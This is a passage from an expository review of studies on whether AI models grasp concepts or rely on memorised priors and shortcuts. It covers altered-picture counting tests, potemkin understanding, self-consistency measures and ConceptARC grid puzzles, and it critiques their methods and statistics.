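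Across five runs of the test, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave their most common answer to a question 93 per cent of the time. For nearly three quarters of the questions, none of the five answers was correct.

Several findings suggest that the models were answering from memory instead of counting. GPT-5 could count chess pieces, so its errors on legs did not come from an inability to count. Moondream-2B, a far smaller model trained to count, got 74 per cent of the altered animals right. People were almost perfect after looking for two seconds, so the extra legs were easy to see. One small model answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal, yet a probe of its vision component could distinguish four legs from five 95 per cent of the time.

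Newer models have done better on some of these pictures. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, which has since been replaced, got 35.7 per cent of the altered game boards right, while GPT-4.1 got none. On the logos, GPT-5.2 got 33.1 per cent right and GPT-4.1 got 12.1 per cent. GPT-5.2 still gave the usual answer for more than half of the pictures in both groups.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, paired original and altered pictures in five areas, from fashion to brain scans. They tested two models from 2025. GPT-5 scored 78.3 per cent on the originals and 46.7 per cent on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7 and 46.6 per cent. But the main prompts reminded the model of the usual fact before asking about the picture. That fact pointed to the wrong answer on every altered picture, so the reminder may have caused some of the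 drop.

Sun and colleagues also gave the models cropped or enlarged views of the altered part. These views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but they had little effect on several open models or made them worse, perhaps because those models answered without using the views.

### Correcting the error with examples

If a model can do the task but answers from memory, a few worked examples might correct it. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026), using questions about legs, colours, shapes, directions and positions. They put up to 32 pictures with correct answers into the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged.

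Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, its accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. Four other families of models with around 30 billion parameters also became more accurate on the two kinds of picture combined. Qwen3.5 went from 44.1 to 74.5 per cent, and Gemma 4 from 75.2 to 86.6.

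Half of the examples were altered pictures where possible, so the models might have learned just to expect something odd. They would then make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. This may have happened to a small extent with counting, where Qwen3-VL 235B gained 29.4 points on altered pictures but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. It lost nothing on ordinary pictures in the other four tasks.

The smaller Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, improved only slightly, and the 8-billion version became worse at judging the direction of objects in altered pictures. Wang and colleagues found that examples do little when the ability is weak or absent. So a model probably had the ability if a few examples remove its error, but an error that remains may mean either that the ability is missing or that the model cannot learn from examples.

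The earlier results from *Vision Language Models are Biased* were less encouraging. When the prompt included one labelled example of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals rose from 9.5 to 25.3 per cent, while o4-mini's stayed below 2 per cent. o4-mini's responses sometimes included doubts about the example labels. Adding a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 60.8 per cent.

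That last score doesn't show that GPT-4.1 had started counting legs. Of the 91 altered animals, 68 were mammals with five legs, so a model that responded to the hint by always answering "five" would have scored 75 per cent. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by balancing the answers in their examples and testing ordinary pictures as well.

### What else an alteration changes

How well a pair of items tests for a concept depends on how well the experimenter controls the differences between them. If the altered pictures come from an image generator and the ordinary ones from a camera, a model could respond to traces of the generator. Wang and colleagues therefore used the same generator for both. Two people who did not know the intended answer then labelled each picture, and the researchers kept only the pictures that both people labelled as intended.

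Image generators can have the same bias as the models under test. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, when asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, often drew the usual four. A tester who did not check the pictures would have marked a model's correct answer of "four" as an error.

Removing the background raised the five models' average score from 17 to 38 per cent. The researchers infer that the background had prompted the usual answer. But removing it also makes the parts easier to find, so the experiment does not fully separate bias toward that answer from difficulty seeing the parts.

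An altered item can also be so unnatural that the usual answer becomes reasonable. A dog that seems to have five legs in a photograph almost always has four, and the extra one is something behind it or an editing mistake. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" could also be about the animal or about the picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) separates these two readings by showing a model a blue strawberry and asking both what colour it is in the picture and what colour strawberries usually are. It analyses only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, so it does not measure how often models confuse the two readings.

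Ambiguity probably explains little of the five models' failure to count legs and stripes. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible raised their average score by 1.9 percentage points.

Sentences have similar problems. "Robin" and "penguin" differ in more than whether the bird can fly, and one word may be more common than the other. Misra and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the probability of the same ending, "can fly", after each word. "Wug" is not entirely new to a language model, because it was the name of a birdlike creature in a well-known experiment with children. When the researchers replaced "wug" with random nonsense words, the models kept the same preference about 80 per cent of the time.

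Even a well-matched pair needs a correct answer key. The properties in *COMPS* came from a survey in which people listed whatever came to mind about each thing. They mentioned breathing for only 6 of the 152 animals. Earlier researchers had treated every unlisted property as false, so a model would have been marked wrong for saying that the other 146 animals could breathe. Misra and colleagues had to add the missing properties by hand before using the list.

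## Language models that can define a concept but misapply it

When models miscounted the legs of an altered animal, they gave the usual number instead of counting the legs in the picture. Language models can also fail to apply what they know when they work only with text. GPT-4o, a 2024 model since replaced, could explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme.

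Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that no person would give this combination of answers. They call the model's apparent grasp of the rhyme scheme "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that, according to legend, the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin built to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why exams work for people

An exam includes very few of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

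The formal version starts from the set *X* of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that might be haikus.

- An *interpretation* is a function *f* that gives each text in *X* the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have.
- A *keystone* is a minimal set of texts *S* such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\*.
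- A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on all of a keystone but differs from *f*\* somewhere else. Each text on which it differs is a *potemkin*.

Keystones are a valid test for language models when *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals *F*ₕ. It is also enough for every interpretation in *F*ₗ to be in *F*ₕ.

The zebra test shows why this condition matters. Suppose that people either have the concept of a zebra or confuse it with "striped thing". A striped sofa is a keystone for them, because anyone who says it is not a zebra must have the concept. A model that recognised zebras by dry grass would also reject a sofa in a living room, without having the concept. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural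 intelligence. If so, testers cannot simply reuse keystones from exams for people.

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues use a correct definition as the keystone. But students often memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. To prove that a set of questions is a keystone, a tester would have to know every way people misunderstand the concept, and the framework includes no method for finding these out.

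The framework also does not account for slips. A person who knows what a haiku is may still miscount the syllables in one, and nobody would conclude that she interprets "haiku" differently. In the experiment, however, every wrong answer a model gives after a correct definition counts as a potemkin.

### Thirty-two concepts to define and use

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), nine ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They tested seven models, all since replaced: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined every concept and then used it in three ways:

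- In classification, the model judged whether a text was an example of the concept. For most concepts there were five examples and five non-examples.
- In generation, it wrote an example that met extra conditions. One prompt asked for an example that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
- In editing, it changed a text to make it an example or to stop it being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

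These three figures are not all on the same scale. A model that guessed would get half the classifications wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The 0.55 therefore means that about 28 per cent of the classifications were wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so 40 per cent of the generated and edited texts were wrong. The detailed results confirm this, because Gemini 2.0 Flash has a rate of 1.00 for generating game-theory examples with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if all its answers were wrong.

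The next table averages the seven models' rates in each field and gives the percentage of wrong answers, with the doubling removed.

| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

The hardest task varied by field. In game theory, the models were fairly good at recognising examples and very bad at constructing them, while with the biases it was the other way round. If the errors came only from a poor grasp of the concepts, a field that was hard in one task should be hard in the others too.

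Some of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A game-theory prompt could require a three-by-three table of payoffs with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse) and no repeated numbers. Someone could understand Pareto optimality well and still get this wrong. One condition, a symmetric game in which no number appears twice across both players' payoffs, seems impossible to meet, because in a symmetric game every payoff open to one player is also open to the other. Only some of the prompts included this condition, so it cannot explain much of the 71 per cent.

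For the biases, the models had to judge whether people posting on Reddit, a discussion site, showed a particular bias. The answer key was the majority view of three psychologists. Some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements, since it is debatable whether someone who complains about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism".

### What the average rates leave out

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. To address the worry that people might fail too, they show errors that someone who understood the concept would not make. But they selected these examples to make that point, so we cannot use them to estimate how often people would go wrong. People who can define these concepts would probably misclassify fewer than 28 per cent of the texts, but it is harder to guess how they would do on the game-theory constructions. Without a human score, the experiment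 shows that models often misapply concepts they can define, but not that people do so less often.

The rates also do not distinguish persistent errors from occasional ones. A model that got three in ten classifications wrong for every concept would have nearly the same average as one that applied 45 per cent of the concepts perfectly and guessed at the rest. In generation, each model made only one attempt per concept, so it is unknown whether a model that failed would have failed again.

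A further analysis suggests that the models' errors were probably spread over many concepts. The researchers simulated a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed it would get ten more classifications right. The stricter keystone improved the results only modestly. If the models had applied some concepts perfectly and guessed at the rest, the improvement should have been large. Requiring three correct classifications would have removed most of the guessed concepts, and the models would have applied about 87 per cent of the remaining concepts perfectly. Ten correct answers in a row is also a high standard. A model that got 72.5 per cent of classifications right, with its errors scattered at random, would meet it only 4 per cent of the time.

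### Models that reject their own examples

A model can misapply a concept because it consistently misunderstands it, like the person with the eight-syllable line, or because it applies the concept differently from one task to the next. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models, the original seven plus o1-mini and o3-mini, write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether each of its own texts was an example. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

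The incoherence score is twice the share of texts on which the model's judgement contradicted what it had set out to write. The average score was 0.22, which means contradictions on about 11 per cent of the texts. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, which means contradictions on slightly more than half the texts.

Qwen2-VL had the highest error rates of the original seven models in classification and generation, but an incoherence score of only 0.13. It may have misunderstood the concepts consistently, which would lead it to accept its own bad examples. GPT-4o misapplied the concepts less often but contradicted itself five times as much.

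A low incoherence score is weak evidence that a model has the concept, because the model chooses the test items. It can write a textbook haiku as its example and a shopping list as its non-example, which are easy to tell apart. A graded discrimination test would also include borderline poems.

A high incoherence score is also ambiguous, because it counts a model's rejection of its own example in the same way whether the example was bad or good. Rejecting a bad example means the model has detected its own error, which Allen would count in favour of its having the concept, while rejecting a good one is a new error. Only an independent answer key could separate the two cases.

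### Is the automatic estimate a lower bound?

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human graders. They gave each model questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and whenever it answered one correctly, they had it write five more questions on the same concept. The model answered each new question and graded its own answer. It also wrote and graded a second version of the answer with a subtle error. The expected grades were "correct" for the original answer and "incorrect" for the altered one.

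The model's grade differed from the expected one in 31 per cent of cases, which the researchers doubled to get a potemkin rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound. They argue that if the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either when it answered (if the answer was wrong) or when it graded (if the answer was right). If the model accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error, so the true rate can only be higher.

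In one example, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. This answer was correct, but the model marked it wrong when grading it.

The argument shows that something went wrong in each such case, but not that the model misunderstood the concept. The grading prompt required everything in an answer, including the reasoning, to be completely correct, so a strict grader could reject a good answer because of a small arithmetic slip or an ambiguity in the question. The chance of a slip also grows with the number of steps. A model that had the concept but slipped on one step in ten would go wrong somewhere in 19 per cent of cases with two steps (answering and grading) and 27 per cent with three (answering, altering and grading).

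If the model is asked to put an error into its answer, fails to do so, and then grades the answer "correct", the grade is right, but the procedure still counts a potemkin. The model may have failed because it did not understand the concept, or because it is bad at making subtle mistakes on request.

The doubling cannot be part of a lower bound either. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that at least 31 per cent of the cases involved a misunderstanding, not 62 per cent.

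The next table gives both automatic measures as plain percentages, without the doubling.

| Model | Contradicted itself about its own examples | Gave an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5 | 41 |
| o1-mini | 8 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5 | 19 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 25 |
| o3-mini | 1.5 | 33 |

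The two measures rank the models differently. The two models that contradicted themselves most about their examples gave some of the fewest unexpected grades, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most unexpected grades but rarely contradicted itself. If both measures reflected how firmly a model grasps concepts, their rankings should roughly agree, so at least one must depend heavily on something else, such as how strictly a model grades.

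### Agreement between answers and judgements in later models

A June 2026 follow-up, Mancoridis and Hitzig's *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten later models on 491 concepts taken from exam and workplace questions. The ten included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025 and since replaced. In each of 12 kinds of test, a model produced something with a given property and then judged whether the result had that property. For example, it might give a correct answer with a faulty explanation, and then say whether the explanation was faulty.

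The researchers rescaled the agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the models wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid, the average score was 0.89. When they were asked to give a correct answer but leave out a key step in the reasoning, and then judged whether the reasoning was incomplete, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. The models may not have noticed that the step was missing, or they may not have left it out.

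GPT-4o, the most incoherent model in the 2025 study, was also among the ten in the 2026 study, where it agreed with itself almost perfectly on several of the tests that used examples and attributes. The 2026 study used different prompts and had each model name the concepts itself after reading the source questions. Self-agreement scores therefore seem to depend a good deal on the choice of concepts and prompts.

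A bias towards "yes" could also inflate the scores. In all four tests that involve explanations, the consistent answer is "yes", so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their scores do not fully separate this tendency from consistency. The 2025 incoherence test was less vulnerable to this bias because half its texts were meant to be non-examples.

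In the follow-up, the researchers ran 200 of the tests five times each with identical prompts. On average, 92.3 per cent of a test's runs gave its most common result, though results were slightly less stable when the model's answers contradicted each other. Most of the contradictions were therefore not random slips, but this doesn't show whether they would recur with reworded prompts or different examples.

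Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested whether models with higher self-agreement scores were more reliable, by checking how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed in earlier AI answers. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for medical exam scores. A model whose self-agreement score was 0.2 higher than another's had about 25 per cent higher odds of repeating a mistake.

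This comparison rests on only ten models. Within a single model, self-agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. Leaving out the test of incomplete reasoning also made the link across models much weaker. But a model can be both consistent and wrong, as a stripe detector would be about striped sofas.

### Separate abilities behind one answer

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) object to the word "potemkin" because it suggests there is nothing behind the façade. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that its own rhyme had failed. Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models contain many partly independent mechanisms, and that explaining a concept, applying it and checking for errors may each depend on a different mechanism.

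In people, the abilities to explain a concept and to apply it usually go together. A teacher can take a good explanation as a sign that a pupil can do the exercise, because the pupil normally uses the same principles for both. In a model, the two abilities can be unconnected even when both are good. For example, Claude added 36 and 59 correctly and, when asked how, described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but researchers who traced the calculation found that it had used a different method.

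On this view, a model's failure to write an ABAB poem does not show that it lacked the mechanism to write one. The mechanism might be missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden by another, and Queloz and Beckmann point out that the model's answers alone are not enough to tell which. Mancoridis and colleagues could accept this and keep their practical conclusion. If explaining a concept and applying it depend on different mechanisms, an exam that tests explanation is still a poor guide to application.

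### Does conceptual structure hold across tasks?

The idea that one body of knowledge lies behind many human abilities can be tested by comparing how concepts relate to one another in different tasks. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, did this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They measured how similar the 30 concepts were in three ways:

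- People listed features of each thing, and others checked which features applied to which things. Things that shared many features counted as similar.
- People saw three words and chose which of two was closer in meaning to the third.
- People rated how similar two things were on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers used each task to make a map in which similar concepts lie close together. They then calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map could be explained by distances on another. Among people, the figures were 96 per cent for features and word choices, 84 per cent for features and ratings, and 72 per cent for word choices and ratings. The maps agreed this closely even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the word choices and ratings came from Americans years later.

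GPT-3, which newer models replaced long ago, did the same tasks. Its map from features accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in its map from word choices, which matched the lowest human figure. But its map from ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of the other two. The ratings map also agreed least with the human maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers. Having models reason step by step brought their maps closer to the human ones, but it made only some models' maps more alike across tasks, and none as alike as people's.

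Since most of the disagreement came from the ratings, GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale, much as the pigeons that pecked the sample only once failed a matching task they could do under other conditions. The comparison also favours people because each human map combined answers from many participants, which evens out individual quirks. Different people did the different tasks, so the comparison shows that people as a group share a structure, but not that one person's answers would agree as closely across tasks.

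Later models seem to do better, though on a different measure. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions and asked for the word each one described, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The prompt began with up to 120 example pairs of descriptions and words. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, gave the exact word for 79.5 per cent of the descriptions after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24.

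The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it gave each word and used this, rather than asking the model how similar things were, to work out which concepts it represented as similar. The pattern of similarities changed little when the demonstrations changed. The pattern from 24 demonstrations correlated at 0.97 with the pattern from 120, compared with 0.80 for a single demonstration.

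The pattern also matched human judgements fairly well. It put 90.6 per cent of the concepts in the category that people had given them, and its correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5 on 48 of 52 scales, such as the speed of animals. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, it predicted 52.4 per cent of their choices. Guessing would predict 33 per cent, and the most any prediction could achieve is about 68 per cent, because people disagree with each other. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, as they might when grouping a zebra with other striped things.

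These results are compatible with those from 2023, because Xu and colleagues changed the demonstrations but kept the same task, while Suresh and colleagues changed the task. A model could represent concepts in the same way whenever it had to name something from a description, and still give poor ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Xu and colleagues accept that models may not use these representations when they produce ordinary text. They found that models whose patterns were closer to Llama 3 70B's scored higher on tests of language and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83 across models). But larger and better-trained models tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation does not show that the models used these representations to answer the questions.

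Researchers could test that more directly by giving one current model all three of Suresh and colleagues' tasks and recording its internal activity in each. If the activity showed the same structure in all three but the ratings didn't match the other answers, the model would have a stable set of concepts that it was failing to use.

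## Grid puzzles that vary one abstract concept

Language models are trained on a lot of text about haikus and reptiles, so it is hard to tell whether they understand these concepts or repeat what people wrote about them. Models can rely less on memorised text to solve puzzles made of coloured squares. A designer can also change the colours, sizes and layout from one puzzle to the next while keeping only an abstract relation constant, such as one thing being inside another.

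The best-known puzzles of this type come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every square is right.

### Sixteen concepts in many settings

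A solver that gets one ARC puzzle about counting right may fail another, and the original collection has no systematic way to check for this. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different", with ten handmade puzzles for each. Every puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 test items.

The setting varies a lot across the puzzles about sameness. In one, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that point the same way. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half otherwise. A shortcut might work for one of these puzzles but is unlikely to work for most of the ten. However, a few puzzles can be solved with the shortcut of copying the test grid.

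With three guesses per item, people averaged 91 per cent across the concepts, the winning program from an ARC competition averaged 51 per cent, and GPT-4, now a long-outdated model, averaged 19 per cent. GPT-4 ran at temperature zero, so its three guesses were probably almost identical, while people could try something different.

Many of the people's wrong answers were nearly right. One person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original. Moskvichev and colleagues took this as a sign that the person had grasped the concept of copying, although the answer scored the same as a blank grid would have.

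### Two puzzles worked through

Asking solvers for the rule as well as the answer can reveal when a wrong answer was nearly right and when a right answer was lucky. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026) with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced. They showed the models each puzzle as images or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour.

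In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured squares and the output is a single square in the colour of the middle one. o3 gave this rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. The made-up rows below show when the two rules agree.

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 5 3 5 5 | 3 | 3 |
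| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 2 4 | 2 | 4 |

Only the last row is a cue-conflict item. The rules gave the same answer on the real test grid, so Claude's answer was correct. Gemini gave a very similar rule, and its answer was also correct.

In another puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. A person and Claude both gave this rule. o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which did not fit all the examples. Gemini sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for each object's colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the test grid, because it depended on the arbitrary digits the researchers had assigned to the colours.

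Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into three classes. An *intended* rule uses the concept the puzzle was designed to test. An *unintended* rule, like Gemini's, fits the examples in some other way. An *incorrect* rule does not fit them.

### Correct answers and intended rules

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 480 items. The models had one attempt at each item and a medium allowance for reasoning. "Tools" means they could also write and run Python code.

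| Model | Text | Text, with tools | Images | Images, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

People, who worked from images, got about 73 per cent right on their first attempt. The model o3 did slightly better than that when it worked from text, but it scored 5.6 per cent on images without tools.

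Beger and colleagues report the classes of rule separately for correct and wrong answers in the settings with tools. Combining the two gives each class's share of all 480 items.

| Model and input | Correct answer | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 21.9 | 30.6 | 1.5 |
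| Claude, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 18.5 | 35.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 5.6 | 68.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 68.8 | 14.0 |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3's accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than the rate at which it found the intended concept, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. About 27 per cent of each model's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure for people was about 7 per cent, although another 19 per cent of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

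Claude's overall accuracy did not overstate its competence in the same way. About 19 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but it also got some items wrong despite stating the intended rule, and these offset the others. Some of those wrong answers were correct grids in the wrong format.

Text probably encouraged unintended rules because digits, unlike colours, have an order and can be odd or even. People saw only colours, and Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if given digits. In a preliminary test on other ARC puzzles, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". The accuracy of GPT-5.2, since superseded, fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the original ARC puzzles and from 23 to 15 per cent on a harder set. They conclude that the model had become too closely fitted to the digits, but symbols may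 also be harder for a model to handle for other reasons. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because the characters would stay familiar.

Claude also used a shortcut that did not depend on the digits. In one puzzle, the task is to identify the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box, which tends to be the colour of the shape that others cover. This rule would have given the right answer for all three of the puzzle's test grids, so a perfect score would not have revealed the shortcut.

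When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated how well the models had grasped the rules. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they gave the right answer, and Gemini did so four times as often. They misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. A model can correctly state that a line should extend to the edge and still draw it wrongly because it has miscounted the squares. Such visual errors affected between 49 and 77 per cent of the items the researchers could assess, depending on the model.

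The need to write out a whole grid also affected the scores. With text and tools, o3 scored 80 per cent on "count" and people scored 61, but on "clean up" o3 scored 47 per cent and people scored 89. Counting puzzles often need only a short row of squares as an answer, while clean-up puzzles require reproducing nearly everything in the grid. The difference between o3's two scores may reflect the size of the answers more than its grasp of the concepts.

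### How far to trust a stated rule

A model could find an answer by one method and describe another, as Claude did when it said it had added numbers by the schoolbook method. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, and it did in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. This rules out many careless or irrelevant explanations, but it doesn't show that the model used the rule to produce the grid. The model could have found the grid another way and then described it accurately.

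The classification also involved judgement. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85 per cent of the time on average. An unintended rule still fits everything the solver saw, so it shows only that the solver generalised differently from the designers, not that it made a mistake.

The rules also varied between attempts. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 items. The shares of intended and unintended rules were stable, but the class of rule was the same in all three runs for only about 55 per cent of items. A single unintended rule is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot find the intended one. Across all its attempts with text, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86 per cent of items. One success in several attempts would not meet Harding and Sharadin's standard of reliable success, but it gives a tester reason to look for conditions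 in which the model succeeds more often.

### Ten test items for every puzzle

ConceptARC has only ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, so it cannot show very precisely how errors are distributed. It has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts, and each puzzle has ten test grids.

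A program builds every puzzle from three parts: a layout, a selector that picks out some of the objects, and an action. Suppose the layout is a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers around the grid. If the selector picks out the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the puzzle tests "inside and outside". If the selector instead picks out the objects above a reference object, the puzzle tests "above and below". The researchers checked every puzzle by hand, corrected the 6.2 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous, and had the whole set checked again. A person who did not know the intended concepts identified the right one for 97 per cent of the puzzles.

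The study tested eight open-weight models, but none of the strongest commercial ones. Qwen3.5-27B, from February 2026, did best and answered 63.5 per cent of test items correctly. The table compares some of its scores with those on the 2023 puzzles.

| Concept | New puzzles | 2023 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 83.3% | 97.8% |
| Above and below | 73.4% | 93.3% |
| Inside and outside | 58.0% | 80.0% |
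| Order | 40.3% | 73.3% |
| Same and different | 36.3% | 95.6% |
| Count | 33.3% | 91.1% |
| All 16 concepts | 63.5% | 86.7% |

"Same and different" and "count" were among the model's best concepts on the old puzzles and its two worst on the new ones. Mondorf and colleagues judge the new puzzles no harder overall than the old ones, and suspect that some models had seen the old set. They also point out that the old counting puzzles usually ask for a separate bar of squares, while the new ones ask for coloured stripes drawn over the grid. Both explanations could be partly right. A tester would have credited the model with a firm grasp of sameness based on the old puzzles alone, but doubted it based on the new ones alone.

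Qwen3.5-27B solved all ten items for 23.2 per cent of the puzzles, and no other model did better. A solver with 63.5 per cent accuracy would solve all ten only about 1 per cent of the time (0.635¹⁰) if its errors were random, so the model's errors were clustered in some of the puzzles.

Differences in difficulty between puzzles are enough to produce such clustering. Suppose a solver got 90 per cent of the items right on an easy half of the puzzles and 37 per cent on a hard half, with random slips in both. Its average would still be 63.5 per cent, but it would get all ten items right for about 17 per cent of the puzzles. The beta-binomial model, which gives each puzzle its own accuracy, fits the actual results well if the correlation between answers to the same puzzle is about 0.4. It then predicts all ten items right for about 23 per cent of the puzzles and none right for about 6 per cent,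 compared with the 6.8 per cent for which Qwen3.5-27B got none right. At that correlation, the ten test items for a puzzle provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

For the remaining 70 per cent of the puzzles, the model solved some items but not all. It may have found the right rule but made mistakes in writing out the grid, or it may have found a partial rule or shortcut that happened to work for some of the test grids. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but looking at which items the model got wrong might. A faulty rule should fail on grids that have something in common, while mistakes in writing out the grid should be more frequent on large or crowded grids.

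Having too few examples can also limit a solver. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, and it got 17.6 per cent of the test items right. With 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4 per cent right and solved all ten items for 58.3 per cent of the puzzles, more than any of the large models solved with three. Three examples may therefore have left that network with several rules that fitted equally well.

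### Grouping by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity just after the models had read a puzzle's examples, to see which puzzles they represented as similar. They compared the activity for one puzzle with the activity for two others, one that shared a label with it and one that did not, and measured how often the puzzle with the shared label was the closer match. Random activity would give 50 per cent.

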